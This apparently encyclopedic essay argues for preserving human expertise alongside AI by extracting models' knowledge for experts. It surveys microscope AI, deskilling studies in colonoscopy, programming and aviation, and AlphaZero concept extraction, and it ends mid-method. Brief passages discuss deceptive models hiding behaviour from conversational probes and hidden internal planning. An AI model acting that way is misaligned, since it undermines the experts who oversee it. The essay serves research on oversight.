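# Preserving human understanding of a domain while AI systems operate in it

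## The argument for keeping experts competent by learning from models

Preserving human understanding of a domain is a proposed safeguard for fields such as medicine, software and mathematics, where AI systems do a growing share of the work. The idea is to put what a model has learned about a field into a form that people can study, and teach it to the field's experts so that they can still check the model. The proposal draws on interpretability, the branch of AI research that looks inside trained models, and on older research on what happens to skilled people when machines take over their tasks.

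Checking a model's findings requires knowledge of the domain. Suppose a model reads a chest scan, marks a small spot in the right lung and reports that it is probably cancer. A radiologist must accept or reject the finding. Accepting it leads to a needle biopsy, which may collapse the lung; wrongly rejecting it leaves a tumor to grow. To decide, she has to know what else produces such a spot (a scar from an old infection, or a blood vessel seen end-on), how the edges of tumors and scars tend to differ, and how fast tumors grow, so that she can work out what last year's scan should look like if the model is right. She learned most of this by reading scans herself.

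An expert who lacks the knowledge to tell a model's right findings from its wrong ones can still click "accept" or "reject". Suppose the model is wrong on 5 scans in 100, and she rejects one finding in five at random. On average she will reject one of the 5 wrong findings and 19 of the 95 right ones. Her hit rate (the share of the system's wrong outputs that she rejects) and her false alarm rate (the share of its correct outputs that she rejects) are both 20 percent. The patients would do better without her. Oversight capacity is how far people can detect a system's errors and correct them without adding as many of their own, and it requires a hit rate well above the false alarm rate.

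Some overseers don't need medical knowledge. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) gives the example of a hospital where one person monitors the system's technical functions in aggregate while medical professionals judge individual outputs. The safeguard is meant for the medical professionals.

### Why a model's knowledge is hard to read

A trained model is a very long calculation that combines the numbers in a scan with other numbers, called parameters, to produce a result. The parameters start out more or less random. During training, a program runs the calculation on one example after another, compares each result with the right answer, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. After enough of these shifts the model performs well, though nobody has written a rule about lungs. Chris Olah, who led interpretability research at OpenAI and then co-founded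 the AI company Anthropic, said in a 2021 80,000 Hours podcast interview, *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, that nobody knows how to write a program that classifies images, but people can train a network that does it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has called developers' ignorance of how their own systems work essentially unprecedented in the history of technology.

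Opening the model's file reveals only the parameters. Watching single neurons, the small units a network calculates with, is of limited help. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains why with a toy example. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread", in which case neuron 1 has no meaning of its own. A network can represent many concepts this way, since 10,000 neurons form almost 50 million pairs. That is far too many for people to map by hand, so researchers have trained smaller AI systems to do it.

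Interpretability research tries to recover a model's concepts and the steps of its calculation. Olah told 80,000 Hours that researchers had understood parts of image networks well enough to write the parameters by hand. In CLIP, an OpenAI model that matches images with captions, they found a neuron that responded to the color yellow, to the written word "yellow" and to the words "lemon" and "banana". But at the time of the interview, the largest circuit that anyone had carefully understood contained about 50,000 parameters, while the largest language models had hundreds of billions. The CLIP neuron also reflected associations that people already knew, whereas an expert gains most from machine-unique knowledge, meaning what a model has learned about the domain that no human expert yet knows.

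### Microscope AI

The proposal to study models in order to learn about the world reached the AI safety debate through *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (Hubinger, 2019), a post that safety researcher Evan Hubinger wrote after long exchanges with Olah. In the comments, Olah called the post a pretty accurate account. He credited Nick Cammarata with coining the term "microscope AI" and said the thinking of Shan Carter and Michael Nielsen had deeply influenced the idea.

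Most plans for advanced AI assume agents, systems that take actions in the world. Under microscope AI, developers train a model only to predict data. Researchers then use interpretability tools to find out what it has learned, and people act on the findings. Olah illustrates the difference with Google Translate. Its users now enter text and get a translation, but they may learn next to nothing about either language. The microscope version would be an interface that lets people see all the linguistic knowledge implicit in the program, and it would not need to translate anything.

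Learning from a model that never acts is attractive for safety because the model cannot take harmful actions itself, and a person trying to understand it has a chance to catch its mistakes before they affect anything. The protection is incomplete, because a model that can predict what a good planner would do may have to do some planning internally, and it is unclear how reliably anyone could detect that.

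Microscope AI is hard to make competitive in businesses that depend on many small decisions, or on decisions that cannot wait, because people still do the work. A translator who has learned a great deal from the microscope still works at human speed, which is too slow for a firm with a million pages to translate. Microscope AI looks better where decisions are few and large, since the time a person takes then matters less. According to Hubinger, Olah agreed that microscopes were unlikely to compete with agents and was mostly betting on other uses of interpretability, such as auditing a model before release. The post suggests that microscopes might still have a chance if the machine learning community turned toward understanding its models, or if a developer had a strong enough lead to accept being less competitive for a while. Two years later Olah still described microscope AI to 80,000 Hours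 as harder to achieve than the alternatives and probably less competitive, though also as "really beautiful". The industry has instead moved toward agents, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) starts from the observation that they are receiving more and more autonomy.

An early practical check was also discouraging. Daniel Filan, reviewing Hubinger's post about a year after it appeared, pointed to Go, where programs stronger than the best humans had been freely available for some time. Players had learned from these programs by copying their corner sequences and by reviewing games against their estimates of who was winning. But Filan knew of no new Go knowledge that had come from examining the programs' internals, and could not say whether this was for lack of trying. This matters for the weaker proposal too, because watching outputs takes much less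 work than interpretability, and an effort to extract knowledge from a model's internals ought to yield something that watching does not.

### Extraction beside a working model

Under the weaker proposal, the hospital keeps using the system that reads its scans, so it still gets diagnoses at machine speed. Meanwhile, researchers study what the model has learned about lungs and turn it into concepts, rules or examples that people can learn and use, a process called knowledge extraction. Radiologists study the results as they would any other advance in their field and use them when checking the system's readings. A hospital or developer that skips this work saves the cost of the research and the experts' hours, a much smaller advantage than the one agents have over microscopes.

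Keeping experts competent alongside a deployed model gives up some of the safety of using a model only as a microscope. People using a microscope act only on what they have learned, so if they learn nothing, nothing happens. A deployed model's outputs take effect unless somebody stops them, so the gain in safety is limited by that person's ability to notice mistakes. Researchers also have limited time to study a deployed model, because developers will replace it on their own schedule, whereas a microscope can stay in the laboratory until they have finished with it.

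The nearest published version of this argument is *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind. It proposes that a language model should do much of the teaching, over a long conversation in which it keeps track of what the learner knows and what confuses them. The paper borrows the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea that people learn most from tasks slightly beyond what they can manage alone. In one imagined case, a chess model finds that a player is comfortable with sacrifices but weak in complex positional play, introduces a new superhuman concept under a made-up name, and designs puzzles that lead up to it. The stated aim is to keep people from falling ever further behind the models they use.

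Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a cooperative model. A conversation can leave out the behavior that a deceptive model would hide, so for high-stakes safety work they recommend tools that inspect the model directly. They see the present, while models remain largely cooperative, as a chance to catch up. The need for cooperation seriously limits any plan in which experts learn from a model and then check its work. A radiologist who learned from the model's own explanations may have learned its mistakes too, and would then find them convincing. Extracting knowledge by inspecting the model is slower but depends less on its cooperation.

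Extraction also has alternatives that need no interpretability. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends giving people some tasks that a machine could do more efficiently, solely to maintain their skills, and requiring experts to justify their judgments in detail, so that people do not end up able to delegate a task but unable to judge the result. Mitchell and colleagues want designers to build support for critical judgment into agents and the organizations that use them. These measures protect what experts already know. But if a model has learned to detect a sign of early cancer that appears in no textbook, even a radiologist whose skills are fully maintained will be unable to tell a finding based on that sign from a mistake. Extraction addresses that gap, so the case for it is strongest where models have learned things that people do not know.

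### The domain, the model and the single output

The safeguard depends on one particular sense of "understanding AI". A person may understand the domain (how lungs and tumors behave), the model (how the network classifies a scan), or a single output (why the network marked a particular spot on a scan).

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) follows John Greco in separating the object of understanding from its vehicle. When a driver checks the fuel gauge to see how much fuel is left, the fuel is the object and the gauge is the vehicle. A mechanic may take an interest in the gauge itself, which then becomes the object. In knowledge extraction, researchers study the model closely, but it should serve as a vehicle through which radiologists, for example, learn more about lungs.

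Someone can understand how a model works without understanding its domain. An engineer may be able to trace a network's calculation and have no idea what a healthy lung looks like. A radiologist can see from a highlighted image which pixels most influenced a model's verdict, but she needs her own knowledge of lungs to judge whether those pixels were a good reason for it. Olah has argued, in a passage that Hubinger quotes, that understanding a model has to imply understanding the data it works on. That may be true of complete understanding, but it is easy to go wrong with partial understanding, and data can mislead about the world. Suppose a hospital sends its sickest patients to one particular scanner, and the model learns to treat that scanner's faint marks as a sign of disease. A radiologist who studied a correct account of the model would then learn how the hospital assigns patients to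 scanners, rather than what disease looks like. Anyone who extracts a concept from a model therefore has to test it against the domain before teaching it.

Domain understanding here means a person's ability to explain, predict and solve new cases in a field without the AI system's help. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists technical competence with AI, including familiarity with how a given model tends to fail, among the other things overseers need. But someone who knows only how a model tends to fail can say that a certain type of scan deserves a second look, while examining the scan again requires a radiologist.

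### Why a stock of correct answers is not understanding

A natural objection is that people rely on experts all the time without understanding what the experts know, and that a well-tested model is one more expert. Suppose A has evidence for a claim *p*, such as that the drug laetrile does not cure cancer. B has no evidence about laetrile, but has good reasons to believe that A has done the necessary research. Hardwig (1985) argues in *Epistemic Dependence* that B's belief in *p* is then rational. But B's reasons are odd, because they bear on whether A knows the subject and add nothing to the case for *p* itself.

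So B cannot check A. Hardwig observes that a patient who suspects a doctor of incompetence would generally have to know what doctors know to find out whether the suspicion is right. Even if B thinks of a devastating objection, only someone with A's expertise can recognize it as one. The radiologist is in B's position, and the model is in A's. The model's record in trials gives her good reason to believe most of its findings, but no reason to doubt any one of them more than another. The hospital employs her to pick out the bad ones.

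Hardwig did not think dependence on others was a defect. One of his examples is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how a given number in it was obtained, and none of whom could have done the experiment alone. If such a team knows its result, people can know things "vicariously", perhaps without fully understanding them. On that view, a radiologist who defers to a better-informed model is behaving sensibly, and in many individual cases she probably is. But Hardwig also requires that a chain of trust end with somebody who holds the evidence, and he notes that bias or bad faith matters less among peers than between expert and layman, because peers can test each other's arguments. The physicists had such peers, but a profession that has handed its subject over to a model may have nobody left who can hold the evidence or test the arguments. *Epistemic Deference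 to AI* (2025) defends deferring to AI under certain conditions, but keeps a role for people on similar grounds, because someone has to notice evidence that the system is mistaken or working outside its proper domain.

What the deferring radiologist lacks is an understanding of why the finding is true. Hills (2009), in *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, argued that testimony, meaning another's word, is usually a poor way to acquire this, even where it passes on knowledge perfectly well. Hills was writing about ethics, but the account carries over. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, spells it out as a set of abilities. Let *p* be "this spot is probably cancer" and let *q* be the reason, a ragged edge and growth since last year. Someone who understands why *p* can:

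- follow another person's explanation of *p*, and give one in their own words;
- conclude *p* from *q*, and supply *q* when told *p*;
- do the same for a case that is similar but different, concluding *p′* from *q′* and supplying *q′* when told *p′*.

Oversight depends on the last item. A trainee could memorize 100,000 of the model's findings, all of them correct, and then see a patient whose spot resembles some of the cancers in one respect and some of the scars in another. She would not know from the memorized findings which resemblance counts. Attaching a reason to each answer may not be enough either. In a case from the philosopher Duncan Pritchard, a father tells his young son that their house burned down because of faulty wiring. The boy now has the correct explanation, but he has no idea how wiring could start a fire, so he does not understand why the house burned down and could not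 inspect another house.

Hills concludes that people build these abilities mainly through practice. Sliwa (2017), in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, treats moral understanding as an ability to know, and objects that Hills's list leaves no room for first-hand experience. This objection would not support teaching radiology from extracted rules. Boyd's objection, in *Testifying Understanding*, is more hopeful for it. Boyd argues that words can pass on understanding directly when the matter is easy, and that what counts as easy depends on the listener. For example, an expert may grasp from one sentence what a beginner could not get from a lecture.

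If Boyd is right, extraction has a fair chance of working with experienced radiologists, who can fit a new sign into what they already know about lungs. It is much less likely to work with trainees who have always used the model and never learned to read a scan unaided. The safeguard would then work best for the people who need it least, and it would become harder to apply the longer a profession waited.

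### The five premises

The argument for the safeguard rests on five claims:

1. When a model does the work of a field, expertise in that field decays or never forms.
2. Models hold knowledge about the domain that researchers can put into human form.
3. Learning this knowledge keeps experts competent.
4. Competent experts catch the errors that matter.
5. Extraction keeps close enough to the model's abilities for all this to go on working.

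The safeguard is meant to prevent the loss of expertise, which takes two forms. Deskilling is when people lose a skill because a machine now does the work, and never-skilling is when they fail to acquire it because a machine did the work during their training. Mitchell and colleagues argue that extended use of AI wears down the abilities needed to oversee it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* lists among the causes reduced practice, missing feedback, and automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* argues that never-skilling can happen because people become experts by repeating narrow tasks, which agents are likely to take over first.

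There is some evidence that models hold knowledge in a form people could use. Olah reports having learned from image classifiers which features distinguish dog breeds. It is harder to say whether this also holds for knowledge that no expert has, in a field where mistakes can be fatal, and Filan's remarks about Go are a reason not to assume it does.

Whether learning from models keeps experts competent depends on how teaching and memory work. A radiologist could master ten new signs that researchers had found inside a model and still lose, through lack of practice, the ordinary skill of reading a scan from start to finish. Even competent experts may not catch the errors that matter. Overseers get tired and hurried, and *Keeping an Eye on AI* warns that real-time oversight may not be feasible for some systems. An expert who corrects many trivial errors but misses the rare fatal one is not much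 of a safeguard.

Even if experts can learn from models, they may not learn fast enough to keep up with new ones. Olah conjectured that models' concepts would become increasingly alien once the models passed human level, which would make each round of extraction harder than the last. Experts could fall behind even if the difficulty stayed constant. If researchers and teachers need two years to extract a model's knowledge and teach it to radiologists, and developers release a new model every six months, radiologists will be checking a system four versions ahead of the one they studied.

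## How expertise is lost when a model does the work

The worry that people lose expertise when machines take over their work is older than machine learning. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described the problem in process plants, where a computer kept the process steady while a human operator watched. Designers had automated everything they knew how to, but the operator still had to notice when the computer went wrong and take over.

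Taking over from the computer requires practice that the operator no longer gets. An experienced operator moves a plant to a new setting with a few small adjustments, whereas a beginner overshoots and has to keep correcting. Physical skills fade when people stop using them, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer may handle the controls like a beginner. Knowledge fades too, because people recall quickly only what they use often. They also learn how a plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the result.

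When the operator has to step in, something has usually gone wrong with the plant. It needs unusual actions, so he ought to be more skilled than average. He also knows little about what the plant has been doing. Operators working manually might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Watching the computer doesn't keep the operator ready to take over. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if the owners installed the computer because it decides faster and better than a person, the operator can't check its decisions as it makes them and can only judge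 whether they look acceptable.

The problem gets worse as the automated system becomes more reliable, because a system that rarely fails gives its operator almost no practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems may need the greatest investment in training. The damage can also stay hidden for a long time. The first people to monitor automated plants had learned by running plants manually, and there was concern that the new systems were "riding on their skills", which later generations would not have.

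A radiologist is in much the same position if a model reads the routine scans and she sees only the doubtful ones. She loses the easy scans, which used to keep her in practice, and practice matters most on the doubtful ones. But Bainbridge's paper is an argument with a handful of supporting studies, and it doesn't estimate how much skill people lose or how fast.

### Deskilling, never-skilling and inattention

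Suppose a hospital's radiologists, working without the model, find fewer tumors than radiologists there did before the hospital began using it. Some may have lost skill they once had (deskilling), or the younger ones may never have developed it (never-skilling). Or they may still have the skill but look less carefully because they have come to expect the model to catch what they miss. The hospital cannot tell which of these has happened from its detection rate alone.

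A hospital needs to know whether a radiologist has lost a skill, never learned it, or is not paying attention, because the remedies differ. A radiologist who has lost a skill needs practice, while a trainee who never had it needs to be taught. To make sure that trainees do learn it, *Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests that hospitals should perhaps keep AI tools from them until they have basic competence. An inattentive radiologist needs a reason to look carefully. Practice and teaching may not give her one, and knowledge extraction would do little to help.

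### The Polish colonoscopy study

The most discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) passes a camera through the patient's bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Higher rates are associated with better protection against bowel cancer, so hospitals use the rate to judge their doctors. AI systems for colonoscopy mark suspected growths on the screen during the examination.

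Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in roughly the three months before the system arrived with those done without AI in the three months after. It excluded the first 100 examinations at each center after the introduction, while doctors were getting used to the tool. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of nearly 28 years' experience.

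They performed 1,443 examinations without AI. They found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before the system arrived and in 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) afterwards. The 95 percent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. The drop also remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex. In the 734 examinations with AI, the rate was 25.3 percent.

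Such a drop could have causes other than chance or a loss of skill. The Polish trial used dates to assign patients to examinations with or without AI, but nobody could randomly assign them to the months before or after the system arrived. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on deskilling and addiction as AI risks, describes the study as though random assignment supported the before-and-after comparison. Random assignment supports only the comparison between examinations without AI (22.4 percent) and with it (25.3 percent), and that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

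Much besides AI changed between the two periods. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, which allowed the centers to take more patients from their waiting lists. They performed 795 examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. If the additional patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before. That would also help explain why the rate with AI was lower than the rate before AI was introduced, but so would deskilling, if the system made up for only part of the skill the doctors had lost.

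Busier doctors may also have hurried. Endoscopists do most of their searching while they withdraw the camera, and the study had no record of how long withdrawal took. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, calls this an important weakness. Zhou also found it unclear whether all the later patients examined without AI had been randomly assigned, and doubted that the results would apply to American endoscopists, whose target rate is 35 percent.

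The centers that started with the highest rates had the largest drops. One fell from 39.7 percent to about 28 percent, while the two that started near 22 percent fell much less. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, because a center that has had an unusually good few months will tend to have a lower rate in the next few, whatever it does.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) relays another objection, from a published comment by Ahmad, who argues that a real loss of skill is hard to square with the fact that neither adenomas nor advanced adenomas per examination fell significantly. The overall count is weak evidence against a loss of skill. It fell from 0.54 to 0.43 per examination, about a fifth, which is the same proportion as the fall in the detection rate, but the study was too small to rule out chance for that measure. The objection is stronger for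 advanced adenomas, which held steady at 0.06 per examination. There is no sign that doctors were missing more of the most dangerous growths, though these were rare enough that a modest decline could have gone unseen.

If the doctors did get worse, inattention is a better explanation than disuse. The doctors each performed an average of 42 unaided examinations in the first period and 34 in the second, not counting those the study excluded. It would be surprising if doctors with decades of experience lost a skill in three months while still using it that often. Budzyń and colleagues themselves suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated, focused and responsible when they work without it. They cite an experiment in which doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopy when AI was on, and a mammography study in which doctors detected less when they expected AI support.

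Separating these explanations would require a different kind of study. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) proposes introducing an AI tool to teams in random order, so that at any given time some have used it for months and others not at all. Researchers would track how much people practice and how much they rely on the tool, then test everyone on comparable cases without it. Teams that had not yet received the tool would show how performance changed in its absence.

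If doctors lose skill by using AI, trials can overstate its benefit. Budzyń and colleagues point out that in many trials of AI-assisted colonoscopy, the doctors working without AI may already have been affected by using it. If so, the trials compare AI with doctors whom it has made worse. Zhou replies that one would have to check each trial's design to know. But the same concern applies to any hospital that adopts a model before measuring its doctors' unaided performance.

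### Colonoscopy studies that found no decline

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed endoscopists at a single Japanese center from 2021 to 2023. Half the examination rooms had AI, and the study matched 2,356 patients examined with it to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. Detection without AI did not decline over the three years. Doctors who were good at finding adenomas before the AI was introduced kept a high detection rate, and the weaker doctors' rates did not change significantly.

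However, doctors can improve through ordinary experience in three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. A letter to the journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), reports that in the study's supplementary data, doctors working without AI found more of the larger adenomas and detected invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of those using it. The letter suggests that the system may distract doctors with trivial growths. This would be a problem with attention while the AI is on, and the doctors' unaided skill could be intact.

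The most direct test of whether the effect lasts comes from Norway. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 endoscopists work without AI, then with it, then without it again, over 5,013 examinations. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimeters, which is quicker to record than how often they found an adenoma because it needs no laboratory analysis. The six experienced doctors found such a polyp in 28.3 percent of examinations before AI, 26.7 percent with it and 27.2 percent after its removal. The seven less experienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9 to 39.5 percent with AI, then fell to 36.3 percent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate was significantly different at the end than at the start.

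Pedersen and colleagues suggest that their result may differ from the Polish one because the Polish doctors did their unaided examinations while still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect may therefore disappear once the AI is gone. Inattention would explain this more easily than a lost skill would, since attention can return as soon as a doctor knows that nothing will catch her mistakes.

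But a trial this size could have missed a real decline. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval is compatible with a fall from 28.3 to about 23 percent, nearly as large as the drop in Poland. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations after the AI was removed. The less experienced doctors were also gaining experience throughout, and the trial had no comparison group of trainees who never used AI. So although they were no worse than when they began, they may have ended up worse than they would have been without AI.

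### Developers learning a new library

Colonoscopy studies mostly concern people who already had the skill. The clearest experiment on acquiring a skill is *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), which studied software developers learning Trio, a Python library for programs that do several things at once. All 52 participants used Python at least weekly, and none had used Trio. They had up to 35 minutes for two programming tasks. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

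According to Anthropic, where Tamkin works, the group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. A gap this large would arise by chance in about one in a hundred experiments. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be chance. Some participants spent up to 11 minutes composing questions to the assistant.

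The gap was largest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors, the skill a person most needs to check an AI's code. Shen and Tamkin's explanation is that developers without AI ran into more errors, had to work out what had caused them, and seem to have learned from it. This group understood more of the work even though four of its 26 members did not finish the second task, which everyone with AI finished.

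Developers with AI used it in very different ways. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted participants into six groups:

| How participants used the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Asked a question or two, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had it repeatedly check or fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
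| Asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Asked for code together with an explanation | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 86% | 24 min |

Those who asked only about concepts scored about as well as the group without AI. Two people who let the AI write the code and then questioned it scored highest, though two people are too few to conclude much from. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so developers who ask why code works might have done well on the quiz anyway. The experiment shows that access to AI reduced learning on average, but not that participants who delegated the work would have learned more by asking questions.

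Most participants had at least seven years of programming experience, so they already knew how to program and failed to learn only one library. They took the quiz right after the tasks, and nobody tested whether the AI group caught up over the following weeks. The experiment therefore falls far short of showing that AI will produce a generation of developers who cannot read code. But the assistant required more of its users than current tools do, because they had to think about a problem to put it into words. Shen and Tamkin expect that people would learn even less from agents, which need fewer instructions.

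The researchers also struggled to keep people from using AI. In the first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway, and in the second, about 25 percent still did despite explicit warnings. They moved to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings.

### Results from other fields

Experiments with students have found similar effects. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students practiced mathematics with unrestricted AI. They did better than students without AI during practice, but worse once the AI was taken away. A version designed to tutor them largely prevented this harm. In randomized experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who had briefly used AI for mathematics or reading did worse without it immediately afterwards and gave up sooner.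 People can therefore score badly because they have stopped trying, even in an experiment that seems to measure what they know.

People who use AI may also overestimate what they can do alone. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles, first alone, then with the option of asking an AI for help, then alone again. In the final stage, those who had asked for help solved 3.42 items a minute, compared with 3.86 for those who had not. Participants chose whether to ask, so weaker solvers may have asked more often. But the AI users also solved an average of 0.22 fewer items a minute in the final stage than when help was available, while the others improved. An employer who judged the AI users by their assisted work would have overrated their ability to work alone.

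Evidence from working professionals is thinner. *Brainrot* reports that in a trial with almost 1,000 Boston Consulting Group employees, those with access to AI did better at unfamiliar data-science tasks. Shen and Tamkin cite Wiles and colleagues, who studied consultants doing such tasks and likened the AI to an exoskeleton because the added ability did not persist once the AI was gone. The consultants could still do everything they could do before.

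*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) reports signs of deskilling among radiation therapy staff who plan treatments with AI. In a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of planners to make a plan from scratch and concluded that their manual skills had faded. Some clinicians had also begun to defer to the AI's suggestions even when these conflicted with their own experience. These are first-hand accounts from people doing the work, but an informal exercise with a couple of planners cannot establish how much skill they lost or what caused it.

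Much of the recent literature relies on the same few results. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study, the Polish one. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) found a shift in how newer cohorts of users practice a skill, but its own data could not show that AI was the cause. For evidence of causation, it relied on Shen and Tamkin's study of 52 developers.

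### Which parts of a skill fade first

Aviation has studied skill loss for longer than medicine, partly because regulators have to decide how long a pilot may go without flying. In a 1971 study by Mengelkoch and colleagues, pilots trained until they were proficient at instrument flying, stopped flying for four months and then took a test. They could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become significantly worse at mental tasks such as remembering procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognizing abnormal situations.

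Computers do much of the work of flying a modern airliner. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and removed the automation piece by piece. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 hours of flying. Only two said they ever practiced with the autopilot and other guidance off, yet the pilots' handling of the aircraft was mostly intact. They missed more of their assigned speeds and altitudes when they flew an arrival manually than on autopilot, but the difference was not statistically significant.

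The pilots made more frequent and more serious mistakes on mental tasks, such as navigating and recognizing instrument failures, than in handling the aircraft. Without the navigation computer, all 16 had to track their position and decide what came next, which none had practiced recently. In 5 of 32 cases they strayed from an assigned altitude, by an average of more than 4,600 feet. The researchers also secretly disabled the warnings for failed instruments to see whether the pilots would notice a false reading and check it against other displays.

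Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse on the mental tasks. An experimenter asked them about every two minutes whether their mind was on the flight. Their minds were elsewhere 20 percent of the time on autopilot and 7 percent of the time when they flew with the least help. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep these skills if they closely follow what the automation does. Inattention is easily mistaken for deskilling, but it could also cause it, because a pilot who stops following the navigation computer also stops practicing navigation.

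Casner and colleagues tested each pilot only once, so they could not measure how skilled the 16 pilots had been before they relied on automation. But the pattern agrees with the 1971 study, and it is a problem for oversight. To catch a model's mistake, an expert has to notice that something is wrong and work out why, which is more like the skills the pilots lost than the ones they kept. A radiologist might still move through a scan easily after her ability to reason about an unusual spot had weakened, and colleagues watching her work might not notice the decline.

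### Size, speed and reversibility

The strongest evidence concerns people who are still learning. Access to AI can noticeably reduce how much they learn from a task within an hour, and those who hand over the whole task seem to learn the least. Researchers have not yet shown that these losses add up over a career. The losses would not add up if people later learned what they had skipped, but a trainee who always has the model may never have a reason to do so.

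Experienced people appear to lose less skill, and to lose it more slowly. The Polish figures are consistent with a drop of under 2 to more than 10 percentage points, and that range doesn't account for changes in the patients. Pilots' mental skills weakened after four months without any practice, but these pilots had only just reached proficiency. Veterans who still do part of the work unaided should keep their skills longer. Nobody has good estimates of how much skill experts lose when they stop doing a task altogether for several years, which is the case that matters most if models take over whole jobs.

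Whether the loss can be reversed depends on its cause. Inattention may end soon after the AI is gone, and a lost skill can probably return with practice. The Norwegian trial is weak evidence for either, because it found no decline to reverse. People who never learned the skill need teachers who have it. Most professions still have such teachers, who trained before the models arrived. Their presence also makes it hard to see how far the problem has gone, because a hospital's performance without AI could look sound until they retire.

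## Extracting chess concepts from AlphaZero and teaching them to grandmasters

The best-documented test of the second premise, that researchers can put a model's knowledge into human form, comes from chess. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to four of the strongest players in the world. A preprint of the study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives more detail about the sessions with the players.

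Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and never saw a human game. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who is winning. A search uses these numbers to explore how the game might continue, and AlphaZero plays the move with the best prospects. An earlier study, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found that researchers could accurately predict many human chess concepts from the network's internal numbers, although nothing in the training encouraged AlphaZero to play like a person.

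Schut and colleagues write H for what people know and M for what the machine knows. The earlier study had explored the overlap, M∩H, but they wanted to find M−H, the knowledge unique to the machine. Their example is move 37 in the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, and the champion Lee Sedol. The move surprised both the commentators and Lee. A program can also beat people because it calculates more, which nobody can learn to do, so they count only new ideas and new ways of reasoning with existing ideas as superhuman knowledge.

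People had already learned from AlphaZero by studying its games, noticing, for example, that it often pushes the pawns at the edges of the board. Schut and colleagues objected that people who study games tend to find what they can already recognize. They started from the network's internals instead, without deciding in advance what to look for. According to Filan, this kind of work had produced no new knowledge of Go.

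### Finding a concept in the network

As AlphaZero processes a position, each layer of its network produces a list of numbers called activations. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues searched has 16,384 activations. The researchers assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, represented by a list *v* with one weight for each activation. Multiplying every activation by its weight and adding the results gives a score for how strongly the concept is present. Other research on neural networks supports this assumption, but the method will miss any concept that the network stores differently.

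AlphaZero's own preferences determine the weights. From a given position, the search finds the line of play that AlphaZero considers best, along with others that it considers worse. If AlphaZero prefers the best line because of some concept, such as more active pieces, the concept should score higher at every step of that line than at the same step of a worse one. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after *t* moves of the best line, and z⁻ₜ those after *t* moves of a worse line. The method then solves this problem:

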